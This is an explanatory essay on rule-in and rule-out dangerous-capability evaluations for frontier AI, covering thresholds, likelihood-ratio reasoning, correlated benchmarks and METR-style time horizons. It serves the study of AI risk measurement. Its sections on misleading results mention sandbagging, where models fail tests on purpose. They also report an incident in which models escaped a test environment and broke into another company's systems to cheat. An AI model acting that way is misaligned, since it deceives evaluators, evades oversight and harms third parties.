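# Rule-in evaluations: measuring how far AI capability exceeds a danger threshold

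## What rule-in evaluations are and why they are wanted

The companies that build the most capable AI systems test each new one for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. A rule-in evaluation is a test hard and realistic enough that passing it is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. Few tests meet this standard. Most can only rule an ability out, because a system that fails them almost certainly lacks it, but a system that passes may or may not have it. There was little need for rule-in evaluations while systems kept failing these other tests. By early 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It said it could no longer argue strongly that the models' risk was low, but could not argue strongly that it was high either.

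### Capability thresholds and two kinds of test

The tests help developers decide when an AI system needs stronger safeguards. Developers set a capability threshold in advance, which is the level of ability that calls for those safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists such thresholds first in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its comparison of twelve companies' policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the company's original policy, of September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

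Anthropic gives a typical threshold in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a new model). A model reaches the CB-1 level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and to use it. Nobody can test that directly, so testers have to infer it from tasks they can safely set.

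A rule-out evaluation is a test that a dangerous system would almost certainly pass, so failing it is strong evidence of safety. For example, suppose the danger threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. Testers might give the system a batch of short exercises like those security students practise on, each a small program with one planted flaw. A system that could take over a real network would solve most of these, so one that cannot is almost certainly below the threshold. A system that solves them may still be below the threshold, because it could get lost among dozens of machines or trip an alarm in the first hour.

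A rule-in evaluation is a test that a system below the threshold would almost certainly fail, so that passing it is strong evidence of danger. Here the testers would build a realistic copy of a defended network, put the system outside it, and see whether it reaches the protected machines unaided. It is hard to explain success except by the ability itself. Failure settles less, since the system might have done better with more time or better tools. (Passing, for both kinds of test, is the bad news.)

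Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, uses the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" and classes most of the company's own tests as rule-out evaluations. Anthropic warns that crossing the mark on a rule-out evaluation does not show that a model has the dangerous ability, only that the test can no longer rule it out. A rule-in result does not settle the question by itself either, because the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy make that judgment on all the evidence together. Each test also has its own pass mark, often the performance of some reference person, which is easy to mistake for the capability threshold but which Anthropic treats only as a reference point.

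### Why the easy tests came first

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, notes that evaluations vary widely in the resources they need and the strength of the evidence they can provide. Rule-out evaluations mostly need fewer resources. For example, a company can automatically run a question set with an answer key on successive versions of a model during training. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several versions of Opus 4.6 and reported the highest score. Its uplift trials, which compare people who have AI access with people who do not, took so much longer that it ran them only on an earlier version, and it used the automated scores to argue that this version was comparable to the one it released.

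For some years, the cheap tests also gave a clear answer. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from early 2025, describes how companies reasoned that an AI that can't do dangerous things must be safe to release. Lawrence Chan of METR told the outlet that the companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify the claim that their models were safe. Researchers call this an inability argument, and it was a good one while models were failing the tests. If a model can't pass a biology quiz, an expensive experiment isn't needed to show that it can't coach a novice through making a virus.

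Even then, the argument had a weakness. A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's best performance, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it "extremely likely" that evaluations overlook important routes to harm or fail to bring out abilities the system has. Testers can partly compensate by using a version that never had safety training or by training the model further on the dangerous task, neither of which a malicious outsider can ordinarily do. But this advantage over outsiders lasts only while the weights are secure, and the paper reports that experts thought it was already feasible to steal the leading models' weights.

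Models then began to pass the tests. A test is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them, and tests were saturating faster each year. Models took years to reach human performance on ImageNet, an image-recognition test. They reached it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a web search cannot answer, within a year of the test's release in 2023, according to Transformer. Buck Shlegeris, whose organisation Redwood Research designs safety tests, told the outlet that he expected inability arguments to fail "over the next year".

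### Righetti's case for harder tests

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), the researcher Luca Righetti asks the reader to imagine being a chief executive who wants to know whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. If it could, the executive will have to take burdensome precautions, which include locking down the weights, strengthening the model's refusals, and perhaps pausing development.

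The executive first points out that models of the time already scored with the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants. A sceptic replies that the questions reward recall of facts that anyone could have looked up. The executive then asks experts for "Google-proof" questions, which a web search cannot answer, about the biology a weapon-maker would need. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, had already asked experts for such questions, and the best models did as well as biology PhD students who spent an hour on each question and could consult anything online.

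That result is impressive, but it comes from a test of knowledge. Laboratory work requires adapting a written procedure, or protocol, to a particular room and its equipment, and a new protocol often fails several times before it works. Righetti cites the molecular biologist Erika DeBenedictis, who compares this to cooking, where a recipe that worked in its author's kitchen may well go wrong in yours. A model could answer many obscure virology questions correctly and still be little help to someone whose experiment has just failed.

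The executive's next test therefore covers troubleshooting. Experts give the model a protocol, describe what went wrong when somebody tried it, and check the model's diagnosis. The start-up FutureHouse had run such a test, and models performed well below PhD researchers. In Righetti's account, this result reassures the executive, because failing this test is some evidence against danger. He adds in a note that the human experts could use tools and the models could not, which may have exaggerated the gap. By September 2024, a month after the essay appeared, the gap had nearly closed. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the protocol questions in FutureHouse's Lab-Bench, compared with about 79% for experts with internet access, as Transformer reported.

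A model that passes may still be unable to help a layperson, because an expert wrote those questions. A layperson may not know what to ask, or may have the right answer but lack the manual skill to use it. Novices can contaminate samples or misjudge tiny volumes, and they usually need months beside experienced scientists to unlearn such mistakes. A test of mentoring would therefore put novices in a real laboratory, give some of them the AI and others only the internet, and compare the results. OpenAI had announced plans for a similar test. Yet even if the AI group does better, a critic can object that the test used a mild virus, which is easier to make than a dangerous one, and that the novices had a professional laboratory, whereas a terrorist would have a garage. The critic can also object that an attack requires planning and materials as well as laboratory work.

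A failure at any of these steps would have reassured the executive, but a success still left room for a reasonable objection. Companies respond by making the next test somewhat harder than the last. Righetti thought this was risky given the pace of AI progress, for which he cites two measures. The UK institute found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, reported a rise from 2% to 71% on a set of software-flaw tests after it switched to a newer model and improved its tooling. If that trend continued, he warned, models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on.

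Righetti also had a political reason for wanting better evidence. He quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Burdensome restrictions on AI therefore need evidence that can persuade people who did not already share the worry, and a high quiz score won't persuade them.

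Some of the objections are weaker than others, which affects how much a pass on the middle tests should count. One reader of the essay, who had learned to pipette in a biology laboratory while at high school, called the lack of hands-on skills a very thin line of defence. The reader argued that many people have spent a month in a laboratory, and that some of them would teach the basics for money, perhaps believing they were running an introductory class. If that is right, a pass on the troubleshooting test was already stronger evidence of danger than Righetti's sceptic allows. How much stronger depends on how likely a system without the dangerous ability would have been to pass too.

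### The gold-standard trial

Righetti's remedy is to decide first what result would convince nearly everyone, and then design a study that could produce it. He proposes a large randomised trial in which people without expertise try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000 and a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage, and would have to do everything alone, including finding and adapting the protocol, buying the equipment and learning the practical skills. They would have about three months, and anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment.

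Each feature of the trial addresses one of the objections. Novices do the work, so nobody can say that an expert asked the right questions for them. They use poor equipment, which addresses the objection about professional laboratories, and they must obtain everything themselves, so the trial includes barriers outside the laboratory. To keep the trial safe, Righetti suggests using a virus that the trial's designers know is defective and that could cause only mild, treatable symptoms, with an expert watching who could step in. A trusted team working with law enforcement could carry out especially dangerous steps separately, but a critic could then say that any step the novices skipped was the hard one. Using a harmless virus also leaves part of the original objection unanswered.

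Righetti conceded that the trial would cost far more and take far longer than anything companies had announced, and that it might prove impractical or unethical. In that case, he said, developers and governments should at least agree beforehand on some tests that would clearly justify action. He also left open whether 5% of the novices succeeding would be alarming enough, or whether it would take 50%. OpenAI had faced the same problem on a smaller scale. It treated an expert's score of 8 out of 10 on written biology tasks as a sign of increased concern, but its researchers admitted that the number was fairly arbitrary.

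Another reader raised a problem with the trial design, which is that both groups might succeed at a high rate. The reader wrote that this would be alarming, but the AI would have made no difference, so adding safeguards to models would probably not reduce the risk. Suppose 40% of novices succeed with the AI and 40% succeed without it. The danger is high, but the uplift, meaning the improvement in what people can do with AI over what similar people can do without it, is zero. If instead 10% succeed with the AI and 1% without it, the absolute level is lower, but the AI accounts for most of the successes in the group that uses it. A trial needs a control group to distinguish these cases, and somebody has to specify whether the threshold concerns the absolute success rate or the uplift.

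The control condition is hard to define because ordinary internet access now includes AI help. Anthropic therefore measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023, which keeps the baseline from rising with each generation of models. However, a company can then find its model well above the baseline even when rival models already offer much the same help, in which case its own safeguards may not prevent much.

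### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic described almost exactly the situation that Righetti had feared for 2025 or 2026, and called it a "zone of ambiguity". Its models could pass most of the biology knowledge tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risks were low, but those results were not enough for a strong argument that the risks were high. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to get stronger evidence, but found those results ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the study finished. Where it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it put the safeguards in place as a precaution.

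Such a precaution binds only the company that takes it. Anthropic had planned to do more when a model reached one of its thresholds, by taking the evidence to governments and other developers and urging them to act as well. But it wrote that "our internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry. This is probably the clearest statement of why anyone wants rule-in evaluations. A cautious developer can act on a suspicion that a model is dangerous, but it will struggle to persuade a competitor or a legislature with a suspicion alone.

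Anthropic gave this account while revising its policy to adopt what it called more realistic commitments for itself, so it had an interest in presenting the science as unsettled. It also listed two other obstacles, which better tests would not remove: a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the strictest security requirements alone.

Anthropic's system cards support the complaint about the tests, however. For the higher of its biology thresholds, which concerns help to state weapons programmes, the company reported that Opus 4.6 had "largely saturated" the automated benchmarks, which gave no meaningful signal for ruling the capability out. In cybersecurity, the model solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, with thirty attempts at each, and 66% of a second benchmark, CyberGym, at the first attempt. Anthropic declared all of its current cyber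 tests saturated and said that it could no longer use them to track progress. The 66% score seems low for a saturated test, but the company had also seen abilities in its internal testing that the benchmarks did not capture.

A score above an expert's no longer does much to settle whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, where the average expert scored 0.221. On two longer tasks covering the whole design of a process for acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a mark of 0.80. From these results, Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the CB-1 threshold. In the card's opening summary, the company states more definitely that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it explains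 that it treats the model this way to be conservative, because full confidence is hard to reach. In a separate test of automated influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test looked saturated and its targets were simulated people.

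When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, developers rely on human judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the levels below which Anthropic could simply have ruled this out, so the company surveyed 16 of its staff. None thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's conclusion rested primarily on this survey.

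The same has happened in biology. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, accepts Anthropic's view that the model probably falls short of CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. But it objects that the finding depends too heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten people, and it calls for new automated tests and for third parties to check the company's claims.

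### Whether, and by how much

In the Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic said it would put less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out", because its revised policy calls for an overall assessment of risk as well as a verdict on each threshold. The problem these terms describe remains. The same card reports that the model saturated many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions.

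A rule-in evaluation might be used to learn whether a system has passed the threshold and how far its capability exceeds it. This excess can be measured in units such as success rate or the length of task the system can complete. A test can show that a system has passed the threshold but be useless for measuring the excess, because once a model solves every exercise, a model with twice the skill will get the same score.

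A measurement of size can also lack a threshold to compare it with. In November 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to produce research reports with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The company judged that the new model remained below the CB-2 threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the verdict. Without that number, the rise from 8.4 to 15 days shows an improvement, but not how close the model is to the threshold or how far beyond it a later model might be.

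## How much a passed or failed test should change an estimate

Medicine also distinguishes between tests that rule a disease in and tests that rule it out, and its measures apply to AI with little change. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, defines a test's sensitivity as the probability that a person with the disease tests positive, and its specificity as the probability that someone without it tests negative. For an AI system, the "disease" is a capability beyond the threshold and a positive result is a pass, so sensitivity is the share of dangerous systems that pass and specificity is the share of non-dangerous systems that fail. A rule-out evaluation needs high sensitivity, and a rule-in evaluation needs high specificity.

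The likelihood ratio combines sensitivity and specificity to show how many times more probable a result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. For a pass, it equals sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). For a fail, it equals (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity. A result with a ratio of 1 should not change the estimate. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, give the usual convention that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence for a condition and one below 0.1 is strong evidence against it. Many tests in ordinary use fall far short of these thresholds. They calculate a ratio of 1.03 for a positive result on one common shoulder injury test, which means that the result is hardly more likely in injured patients than in uninjured ones.

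A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of the test result gives the updated odds, o, and the updated probability is o / (1 + o).

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real test. Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new system exceeds the threshold (odds of about 0.43). They have a rule-out test, which 98% of dangerous systems and 80% of non-dangerous ones pass, and a rule-in test, which 40% of dangerous systems and 2% of non-dangerous ones pass.

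| Result | Likelihood ratio | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the rule-out test | 0.98 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2 | 30% | about 34% |
| Fails the rule-out test | 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1 | 30% | about 4% |
| Passes the rule-in test | 0.40 / 0.02 = 20 | 30% | about 90% |
| Fails the rule-in test | 0.60 / 0.98 ≈ 0.6 | 30% | about 21% |

If 300 of 1,000 such systems are dangerous, 294 of those 300 pass the rule-out test, but so do 560 of the other 700. A pass therefore barely distinguishes dangerous systems from the rest. Of the 146 systems that fail, only 6 are dangerous. On the rule-in test, 120 dangerous systems pass, along with 14 others.

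A pass on the rule-in test is far stronger evidence than a pass on the rule-out test, even though the rule-in test misses more than half of the dangerous systems. This is mostly because only 2% of systems that aren't dangerous pass the rule-in test. If the testers made it easier, so that 90% of dangerous systems and 30% of other systems passed, it would catch many more dangerous systems, but a pass would raise the estimate only to about 56%.

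The updated estimate also depends on the starting estimate. Habibzadeh gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a likelihood ratio of about 10. A positive result raises the probability of disease from an assumed 80% to about 98% for an 80-year-old man, but from an assumed 0.5% to less than 5% for a 25-year-old. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI system is dangerous should move only to about 17% after it passes the rule-in test, and so may accept the result but still disagree with others about what to do.

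They may also disagree about how high the estimate must be before anyone acts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a rule from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A developer should release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who sets L at 100 would block the model at 30%, and would still block it at 4%, after it had failed the rule-out test. A rule-in test would make no difference to this decision. It would matter to someone who thinks the two mistakes equally bad and so acts only above 50%, because that person would not act at 34% but would at 90%. For biology, SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from a biosecurity organisation, takes the regulator's side, because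 missing a real danger could be far worse than a false alarm.

The pass rates are hard to find. Medical researchers compare a new test with a gold standard, a method accurate enough to settle who has the disease. Dangerous capabilities have no gold standard because, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, testers cannot watch an amateur build a biological weapon with AI. Kaur recommends measuring how often a procedure detects a capability by running it on a positive control, a reference model known to have that capability. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never publish the rate. A rule-in test depends most on how often a system below the threshold would pass, and that rate is even harder to find. Testers can try older and weaker models, but these probably pass less often than a strong model that falls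 just short of the threshold.

### Repeated and overlapping tests

Evaluators can multiply the likelihood ratios of test results only if the results are independent. Passing ten independent rule-out tests like the one in the example would raise the estimate from 30% to about 77%. But if all ten tests draw on the same textbook knowledge, a non-dangerous system that passes one will pass the others, so the estimate should still be about 34% after ten passes.

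The tests need to be independent among dangerous systems and also among non-dangerous ones. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* illustrates this with a rare disease for which one positive result means almost nothing. Repeating the test enough times still gives an accurate diagnosis if the results are independent among patients who have the disease and among those who don't. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, found that the accuracy of a sequence of tests depends on this condition as well as on each test's accuracy. They cite earlier work in which an extra test could make the sequence less accurate.

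Repeating a test that every recent model passes adds almost no evidence about whether a new model is dangerous. The new model will almost certainly pass either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same test may have been useful two years earlier, when half of the non-dangerous models failed it. Kaur makes a similar point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its result is not evidence of whether a model is safe.

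Models that score well on one AI benchmark tend to score well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined 96 model configurations with scores on all of twelve benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of benchmarks. A single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Part of this pattern reflects when the models were released, since release dates explained about half of the variation in that component.

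Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how many separate things a set of tests measures. Their figure is 1 if all the tests rank models the same way, and it rises to the number of tests if each varies independently and equally. For a well-known leaderboard with six scores, the figure was 1.7. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that only 12 of 54 benchmarks had a correlation below 0.7 with the others already selected. Average scores on those 12 ranged from 0.36 on a hard benchmark to 0.92 on an easy one. A harder version of an existing quiz may therefore add less information than a different kind of task.

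These are mostly general benchmarks, and a correlation across all models is not quite the right measure. Two perfect tests for a dangerous capability would also agree every time, because both would always be right. Agreement among systems on the same side of the threshold is what weakens the evidence, and these studies did not sort models that way. Zhu also found that several factors together predicted a model's score on a missing benchmark slightly better than one general score did, so the benchmarks do not overlap completely.

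Questions within a single test can also overlap, since testers often write many variants of one template, and overlapping questions each add less information. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, a test of 1,000 questions gives about as much information as 294 independent questions.

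### Failures that mislead

A system can fail a test that it is able to pass, for example because of poor elicitation (not drawing out its best performance). Better tools contributed much to Project Zero's 71% on software-flaw tests. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, exploited only 5% of the flaws in the original test, but all of them with the new tools and repeated attempts.

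A model might also recognise that it is being tested and fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. SecureBio adds that a company could suppress its model's score if a high score would bring regulation.

Even a little of this makes a rule-out test much less informative. In the worked example, suppose that one in ten of the dangerous systems that would have passed now fails, for either reason. Their pass rate drops from 98% to about 88%, and a fail then leaves the estimate at about 20% rather than 4%. More tests may not help. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single policy whenever it detects a test, all the results together can reveal no more than that policy does.

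Chance is a separate problem, and statistics can help with it. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Bukkapatnam and Karuturi ask how many trials an evaluator needs before claiming that a capability is absent. The evaluator chooses a success rate p₀ that would be worrying, runs n independent trials, and checks whether there are few enough successes to conclude that the true rate is below p₀.

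The calculation is simplest when the system never succeeds. A system with a true success rate of p₀ would fail all n trials with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ, and the usual standard for ruling out p₀ requires this probability to be below 5%. By Kaur's figures, ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. An end-to-end attempt, in which the system must complete every step of a harmful project or a harmless equivalent, is too expensive to repeat that many times. By the same formula, ten failures in ten attempts rule out only true success rates above about 26%.

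Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reduce some of this effort by letting evaluators check results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The paper also includes corrections for testing many capabilities at once, since each extra test is another chance to give a false all-clear. With the simplest correction, an evaluator testing 20 capabilities would need 597 straight failures on each, rather than 299, to exclude a 1% success rate. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited claims of absence rested on too few trials. However, their methods account only for chance, so even a thousand failures would be weak evidence of absence if the model was sandbagging.

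Researchers usually treat a test result as a lower bound on what the system can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets the more demanding goal of an upper bound, a number that the model will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular setting. To establish an upper bound from test results, a developer has to argue that nobody using the model will get more out of it than the testers did. A rule-in evaluation does not require this argument, because a lower bound above the threshold is enough.

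*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) is an early attempt to model lower bounds mathematically. It places danger on a single scale, with tests spread along it, and the estimate is the highest level that any test detects. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of the scale, the estimate is on average about 1/k below the true level. The tests miss a system that is a distance d beyond the threshold with probability e^(−kd), so they are more likely to detect a large excess than a small one.

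In simulations by Bova and colleagues, danger rose by one unit at each time step. A detection rate four times higher cut the average delay in noticing that a system had crossed the threshold from 1.5 steps to 0.5. When testing became sparse just above the threshold, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rose from just under 10% to 40% in the less-tested scenario. In the model, a new test is useful only if it targets a level above the current estimate. But Bova and colleagues assumed that a system never passes a test by mistake.

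### Successes that mislead

Systems sometimes pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. For example, the model may have learned the answers from its training data. SecureBio recommends keeping some questions private and putting distinctive strings of text in test files, which can later show whether a model was trained on those files. A fault in the test's set-up can also distort the result, as with Zero Energy, a simulated network that a later section covers.

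A model may also find a shortcut. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score obtained this way is useless as a measure of performance on the intended exercises, but the break-in was better evidence of a dangerous capability than a perfect score would have been.

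False successes do the most harm to rule-in tests, because a pass is strong evidence of danger only if non-dangerous systems rarely pass. Suppose an unnoticed flaw raises the share of non-dangerous systems that pass from 2% to 10%, while dangerous systems pass no more often than before. A pass would then raise the estimated probability that the system is dangerous from 30% to 63%, instead of to 90%. Testers can guard against this by reading the record of how the system succeeded and repeating the test on a fresh copy of the environment, though repetition alone won't expose a flaw that both copies share.

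### Units of excess

A rule-in test that gives only a yes or a no, however reliable, does not measure how far a system exceeds the threshold. In the worked example, a system that barely passes and one that passes easily both end up with a 90% probability of being over the threshold. Evaluators need a unit to measure how far over it each system is.

| Unit | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
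| Success rate | Share of attempts that succeed | Cannot rise above 100% |
| Risk ratio | Success rate with AI divided by success rate without it | Has no value if nobody in the control group succeeds |
| Task length | Longest task, in expert working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate | Hard to estimate once the system solves every task |
| Cost per success | Money spent for each successful attempt | Falls when computing gets cheaper, even if skill stays the same |
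| Skill the user still needs | Least expert person who can succeed with the system's help | Gives an order, but the steps may be unequal |
| Number of people enabled | People who could succeed with AI but not without it | Requires a guess at who already has the materials and skills |

The risk ratio and the number of added successes can rank the same two systems differently. Suppose one system raises novices' success rate from 1% to 10%, and another raises trained people's from 40% to 80%. The risk ratio is 10 for the novices and 2 for the trained people. But among 1,000 people in each group who try, the first system adds 90 successes and the second adds 400. If there are far more novices than trained people, the first system may still add more successes in total.

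An analogy from CSIS helps explain why. A ladder leads up to a gate, the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The gate's height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. Each actor starts with some rungs, such as money, expertise, equipment or staff, and AI can add others by supplying information, writing code or diagnosing failures. The same model might get a trained expert through the gate but leave a novice several rungs short, while a state might already have had all the rungs without it.

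How far a model exceeds the danger threshold depends on who is using it as well as on the model. A model could become much more skilled without enabling anyone new to cause harm, if what people lack is a material or a laboratory that no AI system can provide. Counting the requirements a model helps someone meet would mean little, because nothing makes one requirement equal to another.

The meaning of a score also depends on what the model is compared with. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on uplift over conventional tools. By that standard, a high score for the quality of a model's help may not show that the model exceeds the threshold, if a search engine would have helped nearly as much. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote plans for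 simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with only public tools. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which were which. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain.

Results can also differ between stages of the same project. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (An odds ratio is not a risk ratio. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 82% of the AI group did, a risk ratio of only 1.6.) It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of AI on completing a series of practical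 tasks. The two results are compatible because writing a protocol is one step and the laboratory work requires several more.

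## Tests of graded difficulty

To measure how far a system exceeds the danger threshold, testers can give it a difficulty ladder, a set of tasks ordered from easy to hard, and find the highest level it reaches. The ladder has to extend well above the threshold, or a system that passes the threshold will soon reach the top and testers won't be able to measure further gains. Cybersecurity researchers have built several ladders, and by the spring of 2026 the best models had reached the top of one of the most closely watched.

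### Setting the levels

Testers can order tasks by the skill they require or by the time a human expert needs to finish them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, does both with its "narrow" cyber suite, a collection of self-contained hacking exercises. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of skill. The lowest, "technical non-expert", suits someone like a data analyst, who has a technical background but knows little about security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. AISI uses 70 of the suite's 96 tasks for comparisons over time, and only 8 of those 70 are at expert level.

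A system may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so testers run each task several times and average the results. If the hardest tasks are hard enough, the success rate falls from near 100% at the lowest level to almost zero at the highest.

Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers and governments, turns these rates into a single level. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, Irregular plots the success rate against difficulty and finds the difficulty at which the curve falls to a cut-off chosen in advance, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks at level 1, 60% at level 2, 20% at level 3 and 4% at level 4. Joining these points with straight lines puts the model at about level 3.6 with a 10% cut-off and at level 2.25 with a 50% cut-off. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information but argues that people making decisions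 often need one.

The steps between numbered levels may also be unequal, so a model that moves up one level could have improved a little or a lot. Ordering tasks by how long they take humans makes it possible to measure the steps in units of time.

### Calculating a time horizon

METR developed the best-known ladder of this kind, for software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes human experts. The time the model takes is not part of the calculation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR timed its 228 tasks. Software engineers typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model attempted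 each task around eight times, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, and α represents the system's ability. The slope, β, is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At a success rate of 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon, h, satisfies log₂ h = α / β. The equation can therefore take a simpler form, close to the one in *Think Fast* (2026):

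ln(p / (1 − p)) = β (log₂ h − log₂ t)

When p is 0.8, the left-hand side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 / β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. For example, if a system has a slope of 0.7 and a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the difference is 1.98 doublings, and the 80% horizon is about 2 hours.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
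| 4 hours | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 32 hours | 20% |
| 70 hours | 10% |

A second system with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.4 would have an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, because its performance drops more sharply around the 8-hour mark.

The choice of success rate can affect the measured horizon more than the differences between models do. The system in the table has a horizon of 2 hours at an 80% success rate and 70 hours at Irregular's 10% cut-off. The higher rate suits a user whose first attempt has to work. An attacker who can easily try again might care more about the lower one, since 22 independent attempts with a 10% chance each have about a 90% chance of producing at least one success.

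Attempts at the same task are not independent, however. If they were, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be expected to be all successes or all failures, based on METR's fitted curves. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. A success rate of 10% may therefore mean that the system can reliably do about one in ten tasks of that length, in which case retrying the other nine would achieve little.

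### AISI's cyber horizons

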